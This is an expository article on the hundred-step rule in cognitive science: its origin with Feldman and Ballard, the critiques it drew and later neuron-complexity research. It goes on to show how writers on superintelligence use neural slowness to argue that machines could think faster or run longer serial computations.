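# The hundred-step rule and the serial speed advantage of AI

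## What did Feldman and Ballard argue?

The hundred-step rule is the claim that the human brain can carry out at most about a hundred neural steps in sequence during a quick mental act, such as naming a picture. Naming a picture takes about half a second, and neurons, the brain's signalling cells, take several milliseconds to respond to one another. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, made the argument in their 1982 *Cognitive Science* article, "Connectionist Models and Their Properties". They used it to support a new kind of model, in which the mind is a large network of simple units all working at once, very unlike an ordinary computer. Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human mind) later used the slowness of neurons to argue that machines could outthink people by running faster, or by following chains of steps too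 long for a brain.

### Neurons, steps and serial depth

A neuron collects signals from thousands of other neurons. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, from near the cell body down a long fibre called the axon. At the axon's end, the spike releases chemicals at small junctions called synapses, and the receiving neurons turn the chemical signal back into an electrical one. *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*, published in Nautilus, gives about one millisecond for the fastest synaptic transmission and about 1,000 spikes per second for the fastest firing. Teaching material from the Gureckis Lab, a cognitive-science laboratory, gives a more typical rate of roughly 100 spikes per second, or one every ten milliseconds. Feldman put the basic speed of a neuron at "a few milliseconds".

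A step, here, is one operation that must finish before the next can begin. In the original argument it is roughly one neuron responding to others. The length of the longest chain of such steps in a computation is its serial depth, and this can differ enormously from the total amount of work. Suppose a clerk has to add up 1,024 numbers. Working alone, the clerk makes 1,023 additions one after another, so the serial depth is 1,023. A roomful of 512 clerks can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, and finish in ten rounds. They also make 1,023 additions between them, but the serial depth has dropped to ten. (Some tasks resist this treatment. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the hiding place of the next, extra searchers who wait for the next clue save no time.)

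### The arithmetic

Feldman gave the argument a very compact form five years later, in a report with three Rochester colleagues. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, began with reaction times, for which they cited the psychologist Michael Posner. People can name a picture, or decide whether some sound is an English noun, in about half a second. The neurons that do the work have a basic speed of a few milliseconds. With five milliseconds as a round figure, the sum is:

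500 ms ÷ 5 ms per step = 100 steps

Feldman and Ballard then noted that the best AI programs for the same tasks were much less general than people and still needed millions of time steps. At the speed of neurons, one million sequential steps would take 5,000 seconds, so a person would need about an hour and twenty minutes to name the picture. People do it in half a second, so the brain cannot be running that sort of program one instruction at a time.

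The calculation gives a rough upper limit of not much above a hundred steps for the brain's longest chain, but it doesn't show how many steps the brain actually takes. It also assumes that nothing faster than a neuron's response should count as a step. Feldman and Ballard left this assumption unstated, and people have disputed it.

The hundred-step limit restricts the depth of a computation but hardly restricts the total amount. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used estimates of about 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 connections each. (The Gureckis Lab gives a more recent count of 86 billion neurons, which doesn't affect the argument.) If every neuron responded once at every step, a hundred steps would contain 10^13 responses and 10^17 signals passing over connections. The true figures must be far lower, since no brain uses every neuron at every step to name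 a picture, but they still allow a great deal of computation.

The same numbers show that the steps in "a hundred against millions" are not equivalent. A neuron with 10^4 inputs combines them all in one step, whereas a conventional computer would have to add them one by one. The computer would therefore need about a million additions to match a chain of a hundred steps with only one such neuron per step. Some of the gap that impressed Feldman's group comes from how much a neuron does in one step. As the group argued, the rest of the work has to be spread over many neurons at once.

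Feldman also considered how many neurons parallel processing would need. About a million fibres run from each eye to the brain. If every possible line between two points on the retina had its own detector, all the lines could be checked in one step, but this would take (10^6)^2 = 10^12 units, ten times the number of neurons in the whole brain. A model of vision therefore has to use few enough steps to finish in time and few enough units to fit in the brain, and many attractive schemes meet one of these conditions by breaking the other.

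### What the argument was meant to exclude

Feldman argued against the view of the brain as a stored-program computer. The central processor of such a computer repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, fetches the data, carries out the operation and stores the result. The hardware is a general-purpose interpreter, so one can learn almost nothing about what the machine knows from its wiring. Feldman observed that many cognitive scientists still liked to think of the brain this way, and that they saw no sense in studying neural codes because they could investigate the organisation of thought without caring what carried it out. He granted that this approach could teach them a good deal, but argued that a standard interpreter built from neurons would be too slow "by many orders of magnitude". Many realisations of intelligence might be possible in principle, he wrote, but the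 brain has to use one that is "quite direct".

This conclusion concerns only speed, and leaves open what neurons could do given unlimited time. The psychologist David Rumelhart, who became one of the best-known advocates of the new models, conceded that one could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, but objected in *The Architecture of Mind* that it would exceed the time limit on all but the simplest processes. Feldman still used concepts and relations. In his 1986 report, he assumed that a set of relations among concepts can capture all the knowledge in an encyclopedia, and then considered how neurons might hold it. The speed argument counts against a classical model, in which the mind applies rules to structured symbols, only to the extent that the model needs a long chain of operations to do something people do quickly.

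Feldman and Ballard wanted to replace it with a connectionist model, a network of many simple units. Each unit has a level of activity that it passes on to its neighbours, and the system's knowledge is stored in the pattern and strength of the connections. McClelland (1988) credits the term to Feldman's work of 1981 and the joint paper of 1982.

The 1987 report illustrates the idea with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which first one corner and then another appears nearest to the viewer. The drawing flips as a whole in less than a second, although the apparent depth of many corners and edges has to change. Feldman and colleagues simulated this with 26 units and 138 links. Two units represent the two readings of the cube. Other units represent how a particular corner sits in space, or which of two corners is nearer. Units that belong to the same reading excite each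 other, and each unit inhibits a rival in the other reading. Once one reading gains an advantage, its units strengthen one another and suppress their rivals until that whole reading is dominant. This happens without any unit directing the process or any program visiting the corners in turn.

In 1986, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton cited Feldman and Ballard for the timing argument in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of a two-volume work that did much to spread connectionism. They added that a serial machine takes extra time to process each extra piece of evidence, but people often get faster with more evidence, as when the context of a sentence helps them read a smudged word. This is hard to explain with a serial model even if its steps are quick, so it supports the connectionist case without relying on the figure of a hundred.

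Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski took a similar view of the brain in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (1983), writing that parallelism, "rather than raw speed of the computing elements", seemed to be how it got such jobs done. But the timing argument fits any model that uses many units in parallel and few sequential steps, so it could not settle disputes among connectionists. Feldman spent most of his 1986 report on one of these disputes, whether a concept belongs to a single neuron or to a pattern across all of them, and he needed other evidence to reject both extremes.

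The Rochester group also anticipated an obvious objection from engineers, that computer designers needn't care about a limit that comes from slow cells because electronic switches were already about a million times faster than neurons. In 1987 they answered that electronics had a different handicap. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while on a conventional chip it was unusual for one element to feed even six. They expected the brain's parallel solutions to be useful to engineers for the foreseeable future. They did not consider what a machine with both the connections and the speed might do.

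### A few bits per neuron

Feldman also concluded from these timings that neurons can send each other very little information, since they have only a few hundred milliseconds. He estimated that at 100 spikes per second, one neuron can send another about five bits, enough to specify one letter of the alphabet. He gave no derivation, but a simple count gives about the same figure. In 300 milliseconds, a neuron firing at up to 100 spikes per second can send from 0 to 30 spikes. If the receiver can only count them, there are 31 possible messages, and log₂ 31 is just under five. A code that used the exact timing of each spike might carry more, but the 1987 report dismisses this on the ground that the system is too noisy for "delicate phase encodings" to work.

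A neuron that spends 300 milliseconds counting spikes to receive a five-bit message has used more than half of the time available. For the chain to have close to a hundred steps, each neuron must act on much less information, perhaps only the presence or absence of a single spike.

A neuron cannot send another neuron a sentence, a picture or a list of instructions, though parts of a computer routinely exchange such things. Bailey and Hammerstrom (1986), in *How to Make a Billion Connections*, quote Feldman's statement of the "fundamental premise of connectionism", that individual neurons "do not transmit large amounts of symbolic information" and compute by having the right connections to many similar units. The information has to lie in which neurons are connected to which, and Feldman's group explained that the name "connectionist" comes from this idea.

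An example in the 1986 report, based on work by Feldman's student Lokendra Shastri, illustrates this. A diner choosing a wine to go with ham needs to know how ham tastes. The network has one unit for ham, one for the property of taste and one for saltiness, all connected to a small intermediate unit that becomes active when any two of the three are active. Activity in "ham" and "taste" therefore switches on the intermediate unit, which switches on "salty". Each unit signals only that it is active, and the fact that ham is salty is held in the connections between units. Retrieval takes two or three steps, plus any needed to choose between competing answers, and it need not take longer if the network holds a million other facts.

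### From the 1982 paper to the "100-step program"

The argument acquired its names gradually. In *Rochester Connectionist Papers*, an annotated list of the group's work, Feldman, Ballard and colleagues (1985) call the 1982 article "the basic reference" and trace it to a 1981 technical report that they describe as "much rougher and not to be believed". Feldman also wrote a two-page introduction to connectionist models in *Cognitive Science* in 1985, and Rumelhart cites this introduction for the phrase "100-step program". Feldman's 1986 report uses "the 100-step rule", and the 1987 report uses "this hundred-step-rule", which it describes as a major constraint on any computational model of behaviour.

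The figure of a hundred steps is best read as an order of magnitude, because it was reached from different estimates of the times involved. In 1986 Feldman put reaction times at "a few hundred milliseconds", about a hundred times the switching time of a neuron, which implies a switching time of three or four milliseconds. Rumelhart allowed a full second for the mental act and also arrived at a hundred or so steps, which implies ten milliseconds for each. The figures for computers varied even more, from millions of steps in the work of Feldman's group to "thousands of instructions" in Bailey and Hammerstrom.

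Rumelhart also turned Feldman's statement of fact about brains into an instruction to model builders to look for explanations of perception, memory retrieval and sentence comprehension that need no more than about a hundred elementary operations in sequence. The unit being counted changed too, from a neuron's response to an operation in a model, and the two need not match.

### Fast acts only

Feldman applied the rule to "simple behaviors" and "simple tasks", and did not claim that people can think only a hundred steps deep. McClelland and colleagues wrote that over seconds and minutes, thought has a "distinctly sequential character". Ideas come up, look promising and give way to others, with a change of state perhaps two or three times a second. The limit applies to what happens inside each of those states, which they called the microstructure of cognition. *Concerning the Neural Code* (2018)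 similarly divides thought into "psychological moments" of one or two tenths of a second. A slow and rather disorderly succession of these moments can produce a chain of reasoning, even though the processing behind each moment cannot be a long sequence of steps.

At five milliseconds a step, the brain can take 720,000 neural steps in sequence during an hour of work on a proof. By McClelland and colleagues' estimate, it would pass through roughly 7,000 to 11,000 successive states of mind in that hour, with time for about seventy to a hundred steps in each.

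## Is the limit really about a hundred steps?

Defenders of classical models mostly disputed the relevance of Feldman and Ballard's arithmetic to psychology, not the arithmetic itself. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set the terms of the dispute in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They put the "hundred step" constraint first in a list of reasons why people found connectionism attractive, and argued that the constraint gave no reason to abandon classical models.

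Their main reply was that the rule applies at the wrong level. A psychological theory describes the operations that the mind carries out on its symbols. How neurons carry out those operations is a matter of implementation, and slow neurons limit only the implementation. In their view the rule excludes nothing but the "absurd" idea that the brain implements its programs as an electronic computer does. (This was roughly Feldman's target.)

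Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the point with the VAX, a popular computer of the time. Most VAX programs were serial, but the hardware was highly parallel, since every access to memory sent pulses through a large part of the machine's memory at once. An engineer who knew only how the circuits behaved could not have told whether a program was serial or parallel. They concluded that the absolute speed of a process depends on its hardware. But psychologists can use relative speeds, such as which inputs take longer than others, to work out which procedure people follow.

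They also doubted that a neuron's firing was the right thing to count. Chemical processes in the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs, run on many time scales, and some might matter more than firing for learning and memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore wrote that the constraint "excludes nothing", which goes further than their first reply. But if thought depended on something slower than firing, the brain would have time for fewer than a hundred steps. Only a faster process would allow more steps, and they didn't identify one.

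Their last reply, and the hardest to answer, is that a classical machine can operate on many symbols at once. They cited real designs that did so, such as Daniel Hillis's Connection Machine. So even if the brain has to be parallel, it could still be a classical machine.

### Adding a million to a million

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, then at the University of Edinburgh, answered two years later in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990). They accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation and, for the sake of argument, that one can write down a mental program without mentioning the hardware. But the hardware still determines whether the program finishes in time, so it limits which programs a psychologist can sensibly propose.

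Their example was a procedure for addition: take one from the second number, add one to the first, and repeat until the second number reaches zero. The procedure always gives the right answer, but it needs a million rounds to add a million to a million, and most people can do that sum in under a second. The hundred-step rule therefore excludes it as an explanation of how people add.

The example also addresses the doubt about what to count. Chater and Oaksford allowed that the true limit might be ten or a hundred times higher, which would give the brain 1,000 or 10,000 steps, but the procedure would still be at least a hundred times too slow. Classical programs typically need many millions of machine operations, which exceeds even this generous limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a classical system could meet the limit in principle, and Chater and Oaksford wanted to see one that met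 it in practice. They remarked that if anyone knew how to run such systems in a hundred steps, programmers would already be using the method.

The hundred-step rule easily excludes counting down, but the method taught in school, adding column by column and carrying where necessary, also applies rules to symbols. It needs only seven columns for this sum, so a limit of a hundred neural steps leaves about fourteen for each column. Counting down can also be rejected without knowing anything about neurons, using the test of relative speed that Fodor and Pylyshyn recommended, because it would take twice as long to add two million as to add one million, and people show no such delay. The rule is therefore most useful against classical models of tasks such as recognising a face, for which nobody had a short symbolic method.

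### How long is a step?

*Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997) cites experiments by Perrett, Rolls and Caan and by Thorpe and Imbert as evidence that people can analyse and classify a visual pattern in about 100 milliseconds. The signal has to cross at least ten synapses in sequence on its way from the retina to the temporal lobe, where the brain recognises objects, so each stage takes at most ten milliseconds on average.

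The count of about ten is the minimum number of stages on the anatomical route, whereas a hundred is the maximum number of steps that fit into half a second. Classification also takes less time than naming a picture, which requires finding the word and starting to speak as well as recognition. If a step takes five milliseconds, a 100-millisecond classification has room for twenty steps. That is only twice the minimum, so there is little time for signals to go back and forth between areas before the answer is ready.

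Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011) estimate the timing of the rest of the act in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*. They used recordings of brain activity and experiments that briefly disrupted it to build a timetable for one round of perceiving, understanding and choosing an action. Recognition takes 80 to 100 milliseconds under the best conditions, the person becomes conscious of what they recognized at 200 to 280 milliseconds, and the whole round takes 260 to 390 milliseconds. The timetable is part of their own theory of cognition, so the boundaries between phases are less certain than the total.

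Estimates of the step's length vary even more than estimates of the act's length. Ron Mallon, a philosopher, writes in his lecture notes that a neuron can change state between 100 and 1,000 times per second, or once every one to ten milliseconds. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote of "tens of milliseconds". The table divides the length of the act by the length of the step.

| Mental act | 1 ms per step | 5 ms per step | 10 ms per step | 20 ms per step |
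|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a pattern (100 ms) | 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| One round from perception to choice of action (about 300 ms) | 300 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Naming a picture (500 ms) | 500 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| A slower act (1,000 ms) | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The two outer columns are the least plausible. A one-millisecond step covers only the fastest synaptic transmission and leaves no time for the receiving neuron to gather its inputs and fire. At twenty milliseconds a step, the ten stages of visual classification would take 200 milliseconds, twice as long as the experiments found. With steps of five or ten milliseconds, the number of steps ranges from 10 to 200. A hundred is a reasonable round number for an act that takes half a second or more, but it is several times too high for the fastest recognition.

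The length of a step depends on how soon a neuron responds to its input, not on how often it fires. A neuron that fires 50 times a second leaves 20 milliseconds between its spikes, but a chain of steps passes from one neuron to the next, and each neuron in the chain may need to fire only once.

### How much can a neuron do in one step?

The number of steps also depends on what we call a single step. Mallon compares a step to clicking "print" on a computer, which is one action for the user but many for the machine. Units in connectionist models generally did little more than add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. If real neurons do much more than this, a hundred neural steps could amount to a much longer computation.

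Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to imitate it. Such a network passes its input through successive layers of simple units, and the number of layers is its serial depth. The researchers gave each network the same incoming spikes as the neuron and trained it to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the neuron would fire.

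They began with a textbook model neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) could imitate it almost perfectly. They then tried a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, with the branching shape and electrical properties of a real cell. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate it. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at successive moments in time, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage, using seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version of 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.

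Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors in the dendrites. Their effect depends on the local voltage, so the effect of a signal at one synapse varies with activity at neighbouring synapses, and it lasts tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Taken at face value, the result means that if every neural step is equivalent to five to eight layers, a chain of a hundred steps is equivalent to 500 to 800 layers, and the ten stages of fast recognition to 50 to 80. There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulated neuron, not recordings from a real one. Difficulty of imitation is also an imperfect measure of useful computation. A network might need many layers to predict how a flag will flap in the wind, even though the flag isn't computing anything.

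Later work also showed that the figure of five to eight layers depends on the type of network and is not a fixed property of the cell. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial neuron that matched the same sort of simulated cell with a few thousand adjustable parameters, where the convolutional network had needed millions. As *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) explains, this neuron has internal memory units that fade at different rates, and at each moment a network with one hidden layer combines them with the new input. The memory units replace much of the computation that the earlier network did with layers. The model still performs its updates one after another, so some of the work remains sequential.

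The number of layers needed to model a neuron also depends on what the model has to predict. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers to predict a pyramidal neuron's output, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Studies from that period tried to predict the neuron's average firing rate, which is easier than predicting the timing of each spike to the millisecond.

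A single human neuron may compute more than a rat neuron. According to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, one type of human neuron can, in simulation, produce about 25 simultaneous, independent electrical events in its dendrites, compared with 14 in the rat. Some of the human neuron's dendrites respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a unit that only adds up its inputs cannot do. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, July 2026) reports on another study that found single human neurons more powerful than those of rodents.

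Maass reached a similar conclusion mathematically. He considered the task of checking whether two lists of ones and zeros have a one in the same position. A single spiking neuron can do this if the delays on its inputs make signals from matching positions arrive together and signals from different positions arrive at different times. A network of conventional artificial units can need hundreds of hidden units for the same task. This result concerns the number of units, not layers, but it also implies that a neuron can do more in one step than the early connectionists assumed.

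It relies on the exact timing of spikes, which Feldman's group had dismissed as too noisy to use. The evidence is against them. Maass cites many experiments in which neurons appear to use the timing of single spikes, and Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that one spike carries about two bits, across many species and firing rates. At two bits each, the thirty spikes that carried five bits in Feldman's estimate would carry sixty.

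None of this lengthens the chain of neurons, so the rule still holds as a claim about neural steps. Rumelhart's version is weaker because it counts operations in a model. If one neuron can do the work of several such operations, model builders can reasonably use several hundred.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister are better known for another figure, which is easy to mistake for the same kind of limit. They estimate that human behaviour has a throughput of about ten bits per second. They calculate this by estimating how many distinguishable things a person could do in a given time and converting that number into bits. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about ten bits per second. In their interview with The Transmitter,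 they describe this as a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second (2^10 = 1,024).

Other activities give similar rates. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds to learn which of roughly 2^65 arrangements it was in, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memorising strings of ones and zeros gives 4.9 bits per second, memorising a shuffled pack of cards 17.7, and speech 39. Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, like the hundred in the hundred-step rule. The senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister ask why the brain uses so little of this.

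Neither throughput nor serial depth determines the other. Suppose a chess player thinks for five minutes and then chooses one of 32 legal moves. The choice carries five bits, so the throughput is one bit a minute, a six-hundredth of the typist's. Yet five minutes is long enough for 60,000 successive neural steps of five milliseconds each. Meister told Scientific American that a brain that could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits per second, would produce 10,000 bits per second. Its throughput would be higher, but no single thought would need a longer chain of steps than before.

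The word "serial" adds to the confusion. Zheng and Meister call the brain's central processing strictly serial because people at a party attend to one conversation at a time, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. They mean that the brain handles one task at a time. Millions of neurons can still work in parallel on each task, as Feldman and Ballard said they must.

Critics have mostly disputed how much behaviour the figure covers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that it left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Sauerbrei said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued in a published Comment that the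 unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate includes only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but Zheng and Meister treat small variations in the force or duration of a keystroke as noise. They considered unconscious processing, but their main example was visual learning. Kittens raised among vertical stripes see a narrower range of angles than usual, and Zheng and Meister calculated that a brain that adapted perfectly to this would learn only about two bits. This example doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection, which concerns the continuous control of muscles.

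If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, the whole body's throughput is far above ten bits per second, but the hundred-step limit does not change. Keeping balance takes many signals at once, and some of the reflexes that help cross only one or two synapses in the spinal cord.

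## How is the rule used to argue that AI could outthink people?

Writers on superintelligence compare neurons with electronic switches to argue both that a machine could do the same thinking as a person in less time and that it could use algorithms with far more sequential steps than a brain can complete in a quick mental act. Only the claim about algorithms depends on the hundred-step rule. A machine that ran the brain's steps a thousand times faster would name a picture in a thousandth of the time, whether the brain takes ten steps or ten thousand.

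### The same thinking in less time

In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives neurons a peak speed of about 200 Hz (200 spikes per second) and a modern microprocessor a speed of about 2 GHz (two billion clock cycles per second). The ratio is:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10^7

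The comparison is between five milliseconds for a neuron, the same as Feldman's round figure for a step, and half a nanosecond for a processor. Signals also travel faster in a machine. They move along an axon at 120 metres per second at most, while light travels at 300 million metres per second.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", and by "much" he means several orders of magnitude. He does not conclude that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to do the brain's work, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A cup falling off a table would seem to it to take about an hour to reach the floor, so the emulation would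 gain little on work that is mostly waiting, such as a clinical trial.

One clock cycle does much less than one neural step, so the speed-up depends heavily on how well the hardware fits the task. A processor that added a neuron's 10,000 inputs one per cycle would need 10,000 cycles, which cuts the advantage from ten-million-fold to a thousand-fold. A circuit that added all the inputs in pairs at once, then added the sums in pairs, and so on, would need only 14 cycles, for an advantage of about 700,000-fold.

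In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second. To allow for a neural spike doing more work than a transistor switch, they suppose that each spike's work takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, which still leaves the machine 10,000 times faster than the brain.

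The thousand operations per spike are sequential, so a machine could use any number of transistors in parallel without losing speed, provided that no chain of them was longer than a thousand per spike. The figure covers the effect of a spike after a neuron fires, but not the computation that determines whether it fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation needed well over a thousand sequential operations.

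A rough check suggests that the allowance of a thousand transistor operations per spike is reasonable, though Yudkowsky and Soares overstate it by calling it "very generous". The check uses a seven-layer artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a rat neuron. If each layer adds up a few thousand numbers in pairs, it needs about twelve rounds, so the whole network makes about 84 additions in sequence. At perhaps ten transistor operations per addition, the total is close to a thousand. But the network made a new prediction every millisecond, and a five-millisecond step might need five predictions in a row. That would bring the total to about 5,000 operations per spike and reduce the speed-up to about 2,000.

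All these figures describe what transistors could do if engineers wired them for the purpose. Existing computers spend much of their time moving data, which is one reason clock rate is a poor guide to thinking speed.

A far smaller advantage could still matter. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running 10 per cent faster than another gains more than a month of extra thinking time over a year. If the two had equal skills and resources, the faster one would win any competition between them. Sotala does not cite Feldman and Ballard in the section on serial power and does not need to, because the calculation works for any number of steps.

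### The speed explosion

If fast minds designed faster computers and then ran on them, their advantage could compound. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. When programs as capable as people take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

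2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, speed exceeds every finite level within four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits rule this out, but argues that speed could still rise far beyond the human level before reaching them. He notes that Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

Sotala mentions a more ordinary obstacle, the time needed to build the computers. Suppose that each generation doubles the computers' speed and takes two subjective years to design and six months to manufacture. Ten generations would take about four years to design and five to manufacture, and the machines would then be 1,024 times as fast as at the start. After that, design would take almost no time and speed would double every six months, which is very rapid growth but never becomes infinite.

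The model also assumes that engineers can keep doubling serial speed. Sotala observed in 2012 that computers were gaining power mainly by doing more in parallel, which speeds up only the parts of a task that can be split into independent pieces (a limit known as Amdahl's law).

### Longer chains of steps

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the hundred-step rule in their argument about algorithms in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They cited Feldman and Ballard for the claim that the brain cannot quickly carry out any computation that needs more than about a hundred sequential operations. They suggested that some cognitive tasks might go better if the brain could supplement its parallel pattern-matching with longer sequential processes.

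Bostrom made much the same argument two years later, also citing Feldman and Ballard. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he writes that anything the brain does in under a second uses not much more than a hundred sequential operations, "perhaps only a few dozen". He adds that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to run in parallel, and concludes that a mind with built-in support for fast serial processing could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently.

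A brain that takes five milliseconds a step would need about 83 minutes to run a procedure of a million steps, while a machine that takes one nanosecond a step would need one millisecond. The machine could therefore run the whole procedure as a small part of recognising a face, but the brain could use it only for tasks that can wait more than an hour.

Adding more people would not close this gap. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Bostrom therefore expects large groups of minds to excel at tasks they can divide up, and a speed superintelligence to excel at tasks that require a long series of steps.

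However, a problem that takes one algorithm a million steps may take another far fewer. Chater and Oaksford's counting procedure took a million rounds to add a million to a million, but the method taught in school needs only seven columns. If a brain can solve a problem with a method that takes fewer sequential steps, it matters little that it can't run the longer one.

Even a treasure hunt has a shallower method, provided that the searchers don't wait for the next clue. Suppose there are a million hiding places, with one searcher at each. Every searcher reads the clue there and learns which place is one move ahead. Each then asks the searcher at that place where the next clue leads, and so learns which place is two moves ahead. The next round of questions reaches four moves ahead, and the next eight. Twenty rounds are enough to look more than a million moves ahead, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.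 (Neurons could not do it in quite this way, since every answer is a twenty-bit address and a spike carries only about two bits.)

The searchers save time but do more work in total, asking about twenty million questions between them, whereas a lone searcher reads a million clues. Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar point, that the best parallel version of an algorithm often uses far more computation than the best serial one.

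### Problems that resist parallel computation

Putting a searcher at every possible place fails when there are too many places. A cellular automaton, for example, starts with a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule produces each new row from the one before. In the automaton called Rule 110, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight instructions define the whole system. But a row of 300 cells can be in 2^300 different states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can work out in advance what follows from each one.

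Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use computing theory to describe problems of this sort. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input size N. TC is the class that a network of simple logic gates can solve when the number of gates is at most a fixed power of N and the depth is at most a fixed power of log N. This depth is small even for large inputs. For an input of a million items, log₂ N is about 20, so a depth of (log₂ N)² would be about 400 steps. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not.

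The best-known candidate for an inherently serial problem is the circuit value problem. Given a diagram of logic gates and the input signals, the task is to find the output signal. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, so that each gate's inputs are ready before it is evaluated. One can translate any problem in P into a circuit of this kind, and the translation is easy to run in parallel. A shallow method for the circuit value problem would therefore give a shallow method for every problem in P. Theorists call a problem with this property P-complete. Most of them believe P-complete problems have no shallow method, which is equivalent to believing that TC is smaller than P.

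Liu and colleagues propose that many practical tasks are inherently serial too, including predicting the motion of many colliding objects, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. The case is fairly strong for colliding objects, because physicists have shown that ideal billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can carry out any computation. A general shortcut for predicting their motion would therefore be a shortcut for any computation. The case is weaker for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem has the same form as a circuit whose gates do arithmetic, but for most such problems the circuit has only a few gates.

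They also collect results from AI systems. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model that reasoned at greater length did better than one that spent the same number of tokens on many short attempts and took a majority vote. In a simulated task of moving a humanoid body, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units. These results show that serial depth is useful in practice, but not that the tasks are inherently serial. Majority voting is a crude way to use parallel computation, and someone may find a better one.

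Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the theory. A problem can be inherently serial in general even if a parallel method solves most of the cases people encounter, and an approximate answer may need far fewer serial steps than an exact one. Both limits matter here because people mostly need answers to ordinary cases that are good enough to act on.

Under this definition, a problem could count as inherently serial even if a parallel method sped it up considerably. For example, the method might cut a million steps to a thousand (the square root). At five milliseconds a step, the brain's time would fall from 83 minutes to five seconds.

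AI systems settled many open questions in computing theory in the autumn of 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics and computer science, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a November proof by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson mentions a proof that TC is smaller than P.

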